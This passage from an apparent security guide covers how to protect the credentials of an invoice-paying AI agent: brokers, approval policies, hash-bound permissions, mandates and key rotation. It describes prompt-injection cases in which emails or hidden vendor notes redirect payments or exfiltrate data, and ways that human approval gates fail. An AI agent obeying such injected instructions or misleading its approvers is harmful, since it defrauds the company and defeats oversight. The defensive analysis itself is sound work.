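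5. The broker removes anything secret from the bank's reply, records the payment, and returns the confirmation to the host.

The address in step 4 is fixed because, if the agent could choose it, an attacker could use an email to trick the agent into having the broker send the bank credential to the attacker's server. Step 5 removes secrets because some services repeat parts of a request, which could include the credential, in their error messages.

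The broker should run on a different machine from the agent, or at least under a different user account, so that commands run by the agent can't read the broker's storage. The broker protects only the credentials the company has moved into it. A forgotten token in an old file would still work, as at PocketOS. The company also has to prevent the agent from asking people for secrets. NIST points out that the Model Context Protocol lets an agent request extra input from its user, and that an agent may use this to ask for a password. The protocol's rules warn against this.

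Holding every credential makes the broker an attractive target, and if it fails, all payments stop. The broker is still easier to defend than the agent because it runs a small amount of ordinary code and doesn't need to follow instructions in emails.

A broker guards against theft of the bank credential through the agent, but a hijacked agent can still misuse the credential without stealing it. If the agent requests a payment that the policy allows, the broker attaches the real credential and the bank pays. Preventing misuse therefore depends mostly on the policy check in step 2.

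### Sorting actions by risk

The broker has to sort requests by risk, since checking all of them by hand would be too slow and checking none would be unsafe. In a common approach described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), rules first block the actions that nobody should take, then approve low-risk ones automatically, and a person decides the rest.

For the finance department, the result might be:

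| Request | Broker's response |
|---|---|
| Read an invoice or purchase order | Allow |
| Pay up to £5,000 to a registered account, matching an open purchase order | Allow, within the limits below |
| Pay more than £5,000 | Ask one person |
| Make the first payment to a new or changed account | Ask one person, who must phone the supplier |
| Change an account number in the supplier register | Ask two people |
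| Change who can use the bank account | Refuse |

The blocking rules come first so that a carelessly broad permission can't override them. The register needs more protection than a single payment because one false entry could misdirect every later payment to a supplier, all of them under the £5,000 threshold.

Someone in the company should write these rules deliberately and test them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote their own rules for an agent and others approved its actions one by one. Among the first 94 participants, self-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task required) than one-by-one approval did. Participants may have found it hard to predict what an agent would try. The payment agent has fewer options, so its rules are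 easier to write.

### Limits, delays and a second approver

A ceiling on each payment doesn't limit the total, so the broker has to keep running totals for each supplier and for the whole company. It should also allow only one payment per purchase order.

Rate limits need similar care. The reference software for OpenPort, a system described below, accepts 240 requests a minute from one key at one network address. At that rate, a hijacked agent could make a full day's 400 payments in 100 seconds. The limit is meant to stop a stolen key or a runaway agent from overloading the service or copying data in bulk, and would do little to protect the money. The invoice agent normally makes 50 payments an hour, so the broker could stop payments at 60 an hour and alert someone.

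A delay gives people time to catch a mistake that the rules missed. The broker could hold the first payment to a changed account for a day and notify Norland at the phone number or address already in the register. If Norland hasn't changed banks, it can say so before the money leaves. The delay is useless if nobody reads the notice, and an attacker may time the request for a holiday weekend. It also makes some genuine payments late, so it suits the few payments to new accounts better than the hundreds to old ones.

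The company can require two people to approve the riskiest changes. Each approver needs their own login, which the agent cannot access. The second should confirm the facts separately, because a second approver who relies on the same false email adds only a little protection.

### OpenPort: writes that start as drafts

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that combines several of these controls and stands between agents and an application such as an accounting system. An agent has a key for the gateway but can't reach the application directly, and the gateway lists only the tools the agent may use.

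OpenPort labels each tool by risk. Low-risk tools mostly read data, medium-risk tools make limited or reversible changes, and high-risk tools can, for example, permanently delete records or export data in bulk. By default, a request to change anything produces a draft. A person reviews the draft in a separate administrative system that the agent's key can't access, and the gateway carries out the request only after approval. A request that fails the permission checks or exceeds the rate limit doesn't produce a draft.

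A company can let certain tools run without review, but only for a limited period. For a high-risk tool, the request must also include a written reason. The company can also require proof that the request matches an earlier preview of its effects, and an idempotency key, which is an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries a request. If the first attempt succeeded but the reply was lost, the gateway returns the original result instead of paying twice.

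These safeguards work better against accidents than against attackers. A hijacked agent can invent a reason, and it can attach a new idempotency key to a second payment of £4,180. The company could prevent the duplicate payment by having the gateway derive the key from the purchase order.

A hijacked agent could submit thousands of drafts in an hour without exceeding the reference rate limit, and hide a false payment among them. OpenPort recommends additional limits for each tool, and a cap on drafts awaiting review would also help. The evaluation of OpenPort checks whether the software follows the specification's core rules, but doesn't measure how often reviewers approve a bad draft.

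### Permission for one exact payment

Approval gives little protection if the agent can change the payment afterwards. Suppose the clerk approves a payment to Norland at 09:10 and the agent submits the request again at 09:30. The account number may differ the second time, either because an email has altered the model's output or because that output can vary between runs.

*Approval Laundering* (2026) finds this kind of fault in coding agents, whose software may run a command without first checking that it matches what the user approved. The remedy is a single-use permission for the complete request, as in Santos-Grueiro's system:

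```
action:            pay
from:              main account
to:                Norland, account ending 7715
amount:            4180.00 GBP
purchase order:    2291
valid:             09:10 to 09:40
permission number: 58213
```

The broker puts these fields into a standard format, computes their hash and shows the same fields to the approver. Approval applies to that hash alone. Before paying, the broker hashes the request it is about to send and compares the result with the approved hash. If the account now ends in 7302, or the amount has become £41,800, the hashes differ and the broker does not send the request.

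OpenPort's preview works in a similar way. For a tool t and its inputs x, the gateway works out the expected effect I(t, x) and computes

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

where C puts everything into the standard format and H is the hash function. Including the effect helps when a short request does a great deal. "Delete old transactions" might remove 12 records at preview time and 9,000 an hour later, and the changed effect gives a different hash.

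To make the permission single-use, the broker has to mark it as used. If it does this after paying, two copies of the request that arrive together could both pass the check. If it does this before paying and the connection then fails, its records won't show whether the money has moved. The safest order is to mark the permission as used, send the payment with the permission number as an idempotency key, and repeat the same request if no answer comes. This works only if the bank recognises the repeated number and doesn't pay again.

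### When the facts change after approval

The facts behind a request can change after the clerk approves it, even if the request stays the same. Suppose the clerk approves Norland's payment, and a colleague then pays the same invoice by hand. The hash still matches, so the broker would pay the invoice a second time.

OpenPort has an optional check for this, called a state witness. When the gateway creates the draft, it also computes w = H(C(W(t, x))), a hash of a short description of the relevant records. W might return the status of purchase order 2291 and the version number of Norland's register entry. The gateway computes w again just before it acts. If the order has gone from "open" to "paid", the hashes differ, and the gateway refuses the action and requires a new approval.

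The check detects changes only in the records that the description covers, so it would miss a change of account if the description left out the register's version number. A colleague could also pay the invoice between the second check and the broker's payment, so the accounting system should lock the order until the broker has finished.

An approval is easier to bind to a payment than to a computer command, because a payment has a few fields and one main effect. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) explains that an approval can specify a command exactly and still omit the effects it triggers, and that covering more of these effects means asking for approval more often.

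### Signed payment mandates

In the design so far, the bank trusts the broker. If a thief broke into the broker or copied the bank credential, the bank could not tell whether anyone had approved a payment. A signed mandate lets the bank check the approval itself.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies this idea to shopping. When the shopper is present, the merchant signs the final contents and price of the cart, and the shopper signs a mandate for that cart on their own device. When the shopper wants an agent to buy something later, they sign an intent mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The payment network receives another mandate showing that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

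The finance clerk could sign a mandate each morning to pay any invoice up to £5,000 that matches a purchase order. This is convenient, but a false invoice for £4,180 might fit the terms. The clerk could instead sign a mandate to pay £4,180 to Norland's account ending 7715. That mandate would not cover a payment to the account ending 7302, whatever the agent had read, but the clerk would have to sign a new one for every payment.

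A mandate also settles who approved what, which matters when a company and its bank dispute a loss. Like any signature, it can't show that the approval was sensible, because a clerk who believes the false email may sign for 7302. The bank must also reject any mandate it has already honoured.

### Approval fatigue

Nearly all these controls eventually ask a person to decide. NIST compares the fatigue this causes to an attack on logins, in which someone who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that constantly asks for permission trains its user to approve requests for the same reason, even when there is no attacker. The company then has a record that the clerk approved each payment, but the clerk may not have looked at them.

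Permission prompts may not stop users from approving dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and at some point saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

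Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. A clerk handling the company's money would probably be more careful. The drop over the course of a session is harder to attribute to these factors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

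The result was less extreme in the experiment on self-written rules, where participants who approved actions one by one accepted 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. In ordinary use, people also lose patience with approval prompts, which can number in the hundreds in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval.

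The invoice agent would produce a similar load. At one minute each, 400 approvals take 6.7 hours, which is most of the clerk's day. If only the 3% of payments that involve a new payee or a large sum need a person's approval, the clerk has 12 a day to check, which takes 12 minutes. The clerk could then spend ten minutes on each one, including a phone call to the supplier, and finish in two hours.

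Reviewing fewer requests also makes a real attack easier to notice. If one payment request in 10,000 is hostile and names a new account, a clerk who reviews only the 12 requests a day that name new accounts sees 299 harmless requests for each hostile one, instead of 9,999.

Adding a second reviewer to a bad process achieves much less. If two reviewers each had an independent 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous request, together they would catch about 25% of such requests (1 − 0.864²). In practice they would probably do worse, because each may assume the other has checked.

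Another option is to ask for approval less often, but on larger pieces of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual actions. This may be partly because plans are more a matter of taste, but the gap suggests that people do read them. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce fatigue, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products and research systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan. The clerk could approve a single list of the day's unusual payments, as long as the broker then holds the agent to the exact accounts and amounts on it.

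### What the approver sees

A careful approver can still make the wrong decision if the approval screen leaves out the important fact. If the agent writes the summary on that screen, the attacker may control its content. An agent that has accepted a false change to Norland's bank details will describe the payment as "Norland's monthly invoice, updated bank details confirmed". The coding agents that Choi and colleagues tricked likewise based their explanations on the false data that had misled them.

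*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with supplier invoices. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so the approver would have to know how the agent made the file to see anything wrong.

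The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
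| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen linked the pending action to the relevant earlier steps, in a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Software outside the agent recorded those steps, so the screen did not rely on the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. Stating the consequence added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this further gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

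Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe, which gave them reason to be suspicious. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they did no better with this screen than with the log, approving 7 of 30 such requests with each.

For Norland, the broker could write the screen from its own records: "This payment of £4,180 goes to an account ending 7302. Norland's registered account ends 7715. The new number comes from an email that arrived on Monday." The clerk can then see the problem without having to reconstruct anything. The screen should label any explanation from the agent as the agent's. Approval should take place on a device the agent can't control, because an agent that can click buttons in the clerk's browser could approve its own request.

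Hossain and colleagues also tested the recording software as an automatic gate, without a human approver. It cut the number of attack runs that did harm from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small open model, and from 58 to 7 with another. With each model, the agent completed four fewer of the 120 harmless runs. The gate blocked anything it couldn't evaluate, so when some of the records were missing, the share of harmless runs completed fell to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person, with a note of which evidence is missing. If the broker can't find where Norland's new account number came from, the clerk should see that on the screen before deciding.

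## How expiry and rotation limit exposure

A credential broker makes theft harder, but the credentials it holds can still leak, for example through a backup or a careless log entry. The company may not find out for months. Expiry and rotation (replacing a credential and retiring the old one) limit the damage even if nobody notices the leak, because they shorten the exposure window, the time during which a leaked credential still works.

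### How often to rotate

Suppose a company replaces a key every T days and a leak is equally likely at any moment. A leaked key then works until the next rotation, which is between zero and T days away, or T/2 days on average. That is about six months with yearly rotation and about two weeks with monthly rotation.

Frequent rotation has its own cost, because each change takes work and may cause an outage. Let λ be the average number of leaks per day, d the loss for each day that a thief can use the key, and c the cost of one rotation. The expected cost per day is

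C(T) = λdT/2 + c/T

The first term is the loss from leaks, which grows as T gets longer. The second is the cost of rotating, which shrinks. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/(λd))

Say the invoice agent's host uses a key for a cloud computing service, and a thief with a copy could run up charges of $1,000 a day. If the key leaks once every 730 days on average, the best period depends on what a rotation costs:

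| Cost of one rotation | Best period | Expected total cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| $250, including the risk of an outage | 19 days | $26.17 |
| $50 | 8.5 days | $11.70 |
| $0.10, fully automated | About 9 hours | $0.52 |

The company doesn't need precise estimates, because rotating twice or half as often as is optimal raises the total cost by only 25%. The best period varies with the square root of the rotation cost, so making rotation 100 times cheaper shortens the period only tenfold. Narrower permissions reduce the need to rotate. If a spending cap cut the possible loss to $50 a day, the best period for a $50 rotation would rise from 8.5 to 38 days.

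The formula slightly overstates the loss, since it counts a second leak in the same period as a new loss. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, in *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, give an exact condition for attacks that arrive at random:

c = d((1 − e^(−λT))/λ − Te^(−λT))

For the $250 rotation, this gives 19.3 days instead of 19.1. The right-hand side always stays below d/λ, so the company should never rotate if one rotation costs more than d/λ. That limit is $730,000 in this example, but it could be a few dollars for an almost worthless key.

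### When the damage is quick

The calculation assumes that losses build up steadily. That is reasonable for stolen computing time, but a thief with a payment token may be able to send the whole permitted amount within minutes.

Let a be the time between the leak and the end of the attack. The attack succeeds if the token still has at least that long to run, so for a token that lasts T, the share of leaks that succeed is

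(T − a)/T

If an attacker steals a one-hour token at a random point in its lifetime and needs five minutes to complete the attack, the chance that the token stays valid long enough is 55/60, or 92%. To stop nine in ten such attacks, the token would have to expire about five and a half minutes after it is issued.

The time *a* includes how long the thief takes to find the token. Researchers measure this with honeytokens, decoy credentials that raise an alert when someone tries them. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Entro reports that after it deliberately leaked AWS keys, the first attempts to explore what the keys could do came 17 minutes later on average. A researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy AWS keys in several places. Strangers tested the ones on GitHub within minutes, but took days to test some of those posted elsewhere.

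Someone who tests a leaked key may not be an attacker. Almost all the attempts on the GitHub keys came from a single company, and the researcher noted that security firms also look for leaked keys. Still, 17 minutes is useful for a rough calculation.

| Token lifetime | Leaks that succeed if a five-minute attack starts at once | Leaks that succeed if it starts after 17 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0% |
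| 15 minutes | 67% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 63% |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 98.5% |

Short expiry works best against thieves who find old copies of tokens. If a token sits in a log file for a month before anyone steals the file, it will have expired whether it lasted five minutes or a day. Short expiry also helps against slow attacks. The attacker in the Drift case exported data over ten days, and tokens that expired every hour would have interrupted this if the attacker had no way to get new ones.

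The token's limit on who can receive money protects the company from a fast attack on the invoice agent better than a short lifetime does.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Many leaked keys stay valid for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a repeated test of keys and other secrets that the company had found in public code on GitHub and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked a year later. GitGuardian also gives figures for more recent leaks:

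| Year of the leak | Secrets still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners seem to retire a leaked secret early or not at all. About a quarter of the leaked secrets from 2025 had already stopped working, but fewer than one in ten of the 2022 secrets that still worked at the start of 2025 stopped working during that year.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) found even longer lifetimes. On 10 August 2026, the company rechecked 10,616 AWS keys that had become public over the previous four years and had worked when it first found them, and 88% still worked. Among 2,903 working keys whose creation date it could read, the median age was five years. That median overstates how long keys usually last because it excludes keys their owners had already switched off.

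In 398 of those 2,903 cases, the owner had created a newer key but the leaked one still worked. Some owners may have wanted separate keys for different programs. Others had probably started a rotation but never disabled the old key, which leaves a thief's access unchanged.

Many of these keys belonged to abandoned projects. Among the accounts whose spending the researchers could read, the median July bill was three cents. But 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's AWS account. GitGuardian and Truffle Security both sell tools for finding leaked secrets, so they benefit from alarming numbers.

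*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) scanned about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including AWS, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. The keys had been visible for 12 months on average. That figure understates the full exposure, because the keys still worked when the researchers measured it and they looked back no more than five years. After they notified the owners, about half the keys disappeared within two weeks. This suggests that many owners will act once they hear of a leak, but a key that expires automatically stops working even if nobody notifies its owner.

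### FlipIt: a contest over a key

The cost formula treats leaks as accidents. An attacker who is after one particular company may steal its key again after every rotation. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, model this as a game between an attacker and a defender who both want to control the same resource. Either player can take control at any time by paying for a move. For a key, the attacker's move is to steal it and the defender's is to replace it. Neither player sees the other's moves as they happen. Each player's benefit is

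β = γ − kα

where γ is the share of time the player is in control, α is the player's number of moves per day, and k is the cost of one move, measured in days of control. If control of a key is worth $1,000 a day to an attacker and each theft costs the attacker $50, then k is 0.05 days, or 72 minutes.

The defender can make theft unprofitable by rotating the key often enough. An attacker who knows exactly when the key changes and steals each new one immediately controls it for the whole rotation period T, so theft is profitable only if T is longer than 72 minutes. Rotating more often than that deters a rational attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule and steals the key at a random moment controls it for T/2 on average, so rotating slightly more often than every 144 minutes is enough.

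The defender also pays for every move. If one rotation costs $50, hourly rotation costs $1,200 a day, which is more than the key is worth in this example. At ten cents a rotation, the daily cost is $2.40. van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise companies to design systems in which the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's. One way to do this is to issue short-lived certificates to programs automatically, as SPIFFE does. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, also suggests making theft more expensive by splitting a key across several servers, so that an attacker has to break into all of them.

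Bowers and colleagues work through an example in which a company has 10,000 keys protecting its employees' documents. Stealing all of them costs an attacker $10,000, and each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year. The theft therefore takes three months to pay for itself, and rotating the keys slightly more often than every three months deters it. At $1 per rotation, the company spends about $4 per key per year, while each stolen key would cost it $200 a year.

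The result depends heavily on the attacker earning much less than the company loses. If the attacker could earn as much from each key as the company loses, $200 a year, the theft would pay for itself in under two days. The company would then have to rotate each key about 200 times a year, which would cost $200, as much as it would lose by letting the attacker keep using the key.

### Fixed and random schedules

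A slow, predictable rotation schedule can be useless against an attacker who learns it. Bowers and colleagues consider an email account that is worth $2 a day to either the company or an attacker. The company resets the password every 90 days, at a cost of $17 each time. The attacker steals the new password right after each reset and controls the account nearly all the time, so the company gets almost nothing for its money.

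One recommendation is to reset passwords at random intervals, so that an attacker can't tell when the next reset is coming. How much this helps depends on what a theft costs the attacker. If stealing the password costs $20, the company's best plan is to reset it every ten days on average. The attacker then gives up, and the company comes out 30 cents a day ahead after paying for the resets. If a theft costs $10, the best plan is to reset about every 116 days. The company then gains only 14 cents a day, and the attacker gains $1.46 a day.

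Laszka and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that the company should rotate on a fixed schedule and announce it. They assume that the attacker notices immediately when a credential stops working, and that each new theft takes some time. The attacker's best plan is then either to start again at once or to give up. Hiding the date of the next rotation therefore doesn't help the company, but publicly committing to rotate often may deter the attacker.

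The time a theft takes makes a large difference. If it takes τ on average, with the random timing that Laszka and colleagues use in their examples, the attacker expects to control the key in each period for

T − τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))

In the earlier example, the attacker needed at least 72 minutes of control to cover the $50 cost of a theft. If each theft takes a day on average, rotating the key every eight hours is enough to deter the attacker, because the key changes before most attempts succeed.

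The right model depends on how the attacker gets the key. If every new key appears in a log file that the attacker can read, the attacker can steal each one immediately, and a slow fixed schedule is a poor defence. If the attacker has to trick an employee each time, the theft takes time and has to start again after every rotation. The choice between fixed and random schedules matters less for an agent's tokens, because software can renew them so often that knowing the schedule hardly helps the attacker.

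### When the attacker receives the new credential too

In both models, replacing the credential takes control away from the attacker. With an agent, this works only if the attacker has only a copy of the credential.

| What the attacker has | Does a new access token end the attacker's access? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the old access token | Yes, once the old token stops working |
| A copy of the refresh token | No, the attacker can request new access tokens too |
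| Continuing access to the agent's machine | No, the attacker can copy each new token |
| Influence over the agent's context | No, the host attaches the new token to the attacker's payment |
| Control of the server that issues tokens | No, the attacker can issue more |

A company can rebuild the agent's machine each time it replaces the credentials, which also removes malware that was copying them. Bowers and colleagues point out that a company can restore a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on shared hardware, from a clean copy within minutes. Rebuilding fails if the clean copy has the same security flaw, or if the new machine loads the same poisoned notes.

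If the cause of a leak isn't fixed, it can also expose every replacement secret. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* describes an experiment in which the security company Clutch rotated secrets every hour and leaked each new one. Attackers compromised them at the same rate as before. Rotation limits how long attackers can use a secret, but it isn't meant to stop them from finding one that has just been published. Clutch presents the result as a failure of rotation, but it shows that rotation is no substitute for fixing the leak.

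Rotating keys may not end the exposure on the websites that Demir and colleagues studied. Of the keys exposed in JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser, 62% appeared only in files that automated tools had assembled for publication. If such a tool copies the current key into those files every time it runs, it will publish the new key after each rotation.

### Why password expiry fell out of favour

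For decades, employers made staff change their passwords every few months. Like rotation, this was meant to cut off anyone who had learned the old password. It worked badly because people tend to choose a new password that resembles the old one.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether an old password can be used to guess later ones, using 7,752 former accounts at a university that required a new password every three months. Their program applied common changes to an old password, such as replacing a 1 with a 2 or moving the digits to the front. With no limit on guesses, it found a later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. With a smaller set of changes, it found one in 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a real login page.

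The sample probably leaned towards weak passwords, because the researchers could only study accounts for which they had already cracked at least one password. Even so, an attacker with an old password had a good chance of keeping access after a password change.

NIST recommended regular password changes in 2004 but advised against them in 2017, according to *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2025). NIST reasoned that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and that attackers can guess the usual small changes. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. The paper cites a 2018 survey which found that new passwords were usually about as secure as the old ones.

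NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* now forbids services that follow the standard from requiring periodic password changes, but they must force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised. Of the 135 universities and colleges that Apthorpe and colleagues examined, 27% still required everyone to change passwords regularly.

None of this is a reason to stop rotating an agent's credentials. When software generates a random 128-bit token, it picks from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values, and the old token gives no clue to the new one. Frequent replacement doesn't make the tokens weaker either. The old problem returns only if an employee makes up keys by hand and changes "invoice-agent-11" to "invoice-agent-12".

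Neither password expiry nor token expiry helps against an attacker who plans to do all the damage immediately. Zhang and colleagues quote this concession from a 2006 blog post defending password expiry, and it also applies to a thief who needs only five minutes with a one-hour payment token.

### Shorter lifetimes for web certificates

While NIST was abandoning password expiry, browser makers were pushing to shorten the lifetimes of the certificates that identify websites. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

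If a website's private key leaks at a random time, the thief can use it with the current certificate for an average of 199 days under the old limit and 23.5 days under the final one. Expiry is especially useful here because browsers don't always detect when an issuer cancels a certificate early. Software can handle the renewals, and nobody has to remember anything new.

Renewing a website's certificate protects against a stolen private key only if the site also creates a new key. If it keeps the old key, the thief can use it with the new certificate, because certificates are public. The same is true of an agent whose host renews its certificate without changing the key.

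## What frequent rotation costs and how it fails

Each time a company replaces a key, it has to get the new one to every program that needs it before the old one stops working. If an agent doesn't get the new key in time, it loses access along with anyone who stole the old one.

### The safe order

To replace the bank credential that pays the invoice agent's suppliers, the company should go through four steps:

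1. **Create.** The bank issues a second credential while the first still works.
2. **Deploy.** The company installs the new credential in the broker, the service that makes payments on the agent's behalf.
3. **Confirm use.** The bank's logs show requests arriving with the new credential and none with the old one.
4. **Retire.** The company disables the old credential, waits to see whether anything fails, and then deletes it.

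Step 3 has to use the bank's records, because the broker's settings show only which credential it is supposed to use. Disabling the old credential before deleting it lets the company quickly re-enable it if a forgotten program still needs it.

Both credentials work during the overlap between steps 1 and 4, which has to last until the slowest program has switched. If the broker loads new settings only when it restarts each night, the overlap must be at least a day. A stolen old key also keeps working during the overlap. If keys rotate every T days and the old key works for another v days, the average exposure window grows from T/2 to T/2 + v days. With monthly rotation and a one-day overlap, that is about 16 days. With daily rotation and the same overlap, it is 1.5 days, two-thirds of which comes from the overlap. Rotating more than once a day barely shortens the window unless the overlap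 shrinks too.

### Cloudflare's R2 outage

The internet services company Cloudflare rotates the credential that connects the public side of R2, its file storage service, to the storage servers behind it. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, describes a rotation that went wrong:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:49 | Engineers create a new credential and keep the old one |
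| 20:19 | They deploy the new one but leave out the option that selects the production system, so it goes to a development copy |
| 20:37 | They delete the old credential |
| 21:38 | Customers' requests start to fail |
| 22:15 | The engineers suspect that the new credential is spreading too slowly, and create another |
| 22:30 | They deploy that one to the wrong system too |
| 22:36 | They find the mistake in the production system's release history |
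| 22:45 | They deploy to the right system, and R2 recovers |

For 67 minutes, all writes and about 35% of reads failed. Many of the other reads succeeded because the files were cached, and Cloudflare lost no stored data.

The deletion took time to reach all the storage servers, so nothing seemed wrong for an hour. Failures then rose gradually, which misled the engineers about the cause. They took 58 minutes to find the mistake and nine minutes to fix it.

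Cloudflare's procedure included a check, but only as the last step, after the deletion. The engineers also relied on measures of whether R2 was working, and R2 kept working as long as the storage servers accepted the old credential. Cloudflare now logs the last characters of the credential's identifier, and engineers must find those of the new credential in the storage servers' logs before they delete the old credential. They must also rotate keys through a release tool that selects the right system. A new written rule requires two people to take part, but Jones says this was already the informal standard, so the log check is probably the more useful change.

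### When parallel agents share a refresh token

Rotation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. The IETF's guidance requires servers to detect theft of the refresh tokens they issue to programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as an app on a user's computer. One permitted method is to make each refresh token work only once. The server returns a new refresh token with every new access token, and if anyone presents a used one, the server treats that as a sign that a thief has a copy.

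Suppose the company runs two sessions of the invoice agent to clear a backlog. Both use the same login to the accounting system, and their access tokens last an hour.

| Time | Event | Refresh token that works |
|---|---|---|
| 09:59:58 | Sessions A and B both hold refresh token R1 and find that their access token is about to expire | R1 |
| 09:59:59 | A sends R1 and receives R2 with a new access token | R2 |
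| 10:00:00 | B sends R1, which the server has already retired | R2 |
| 10:00:01 | The server can't tell which sender is the thief, so it revokes R2 | None |
| 10:59:59 | A's access token expires, and the server refuses R2 | None |

B stops immediately and A stops an hour later, and neither can continue until someone logs in again. Some servers cut off both at once. According to WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026), the login provider Auth0 invalidates every token descended from the same login, including the one it just issued.

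Users of coding agents have often run into this race because they run several sessions under one account. In an early GitHub report about Claude Code, carried by SynapseAI, a site that reposts error reports, the user blamed simultaneous refreshes of one token, and the only workaround was to close old sessions. SynapseAI's *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session during parallel agent spawns* reposts another user's report of a main session that sometimes lost its login partway through a job when it started three or four agents in parallel. That user's workaround was to run no more than three and start them 30 seconds apart. Anthropic (2026) released a fix on 20 March for sessions that needed repeated logins after another session had refreshed its token.

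Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a similar fault. Chen's *Fix*, a code change from the same month, traces it to processes left running in the background. One process refreshed the token and saved the new one to disk, but a second process still had the old token in memory and sent that. The second process kept the old token after its request failed, so it could repeat the request indefinitely. With the fix, a process checks the disk before it refreshes. In a test with two processes, the server received the same token twice before the change and once after it. The second process slept while the first refreshed, so the test didn't cover simultaneous refreshes.

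Checking the disk also can't help processes that run on different machines. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* therefore tells developers to give each machine, or each series of jobs that run one after another, its own login file. It also warns against restoring the original file before every job, because that discards the refreshed tokens. A company that rebuilds an agent's machine from a clean copy after a suspected intrusion could make the same mistake if the copy includes an old refresh token.

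### Locks, conditional writes and grace periods

A lock lets only one worker refresh the token at a time. In practice it has to expire, or a worker that crashed would block the rest forever. WorkOS, which sells a service that manages such tokens, gives an example with a ten-second lock. Worker A takes the lock and freezes three seconds later. At ten seconds the lock expires, and worker B takes it and refreshes the token. When A resumes, it continues as if it still held the lock. Locks therefore make duplicate refreshes rarer but don't rule them out.

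A conditional write prevents a slow worker from overwriting a newer token with an older one. The database stores a version number with the token, and a worker may save a new token only if that number hasn't changed since the worker read it. If B has already raised the version from 7 to 8, the database rejects A's write, and A loads B's token instead. But both workers may already have sent R1 to the server, and that alone can trigger the server's theft detection.

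Only the server can prevent a false alarm once both requests have arrived. It can allow a grace period in which it answers a repeated refresh token with the same new tokens it sent the first time. WorkOS's *Session resilience* gives a 30-second period for the company's own login product, and WorkOS reports that its competitor Okta uses 30 seconds by default and allows up to 60. A grace period also helps when the network fails after the server has replaced the token but before the agent receives the new one, because the agent can repeat the request.

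A thief can also use the grace period. If someone has copied R1 and sends it within 30 seconds of session A sending it, the server returns R2 to the thief and raises no alarm. The thief and the agent then hold identical access tokens that expire together, so their next refreshes may well fall within one grace period again. The thief could keep access this way for a long time.

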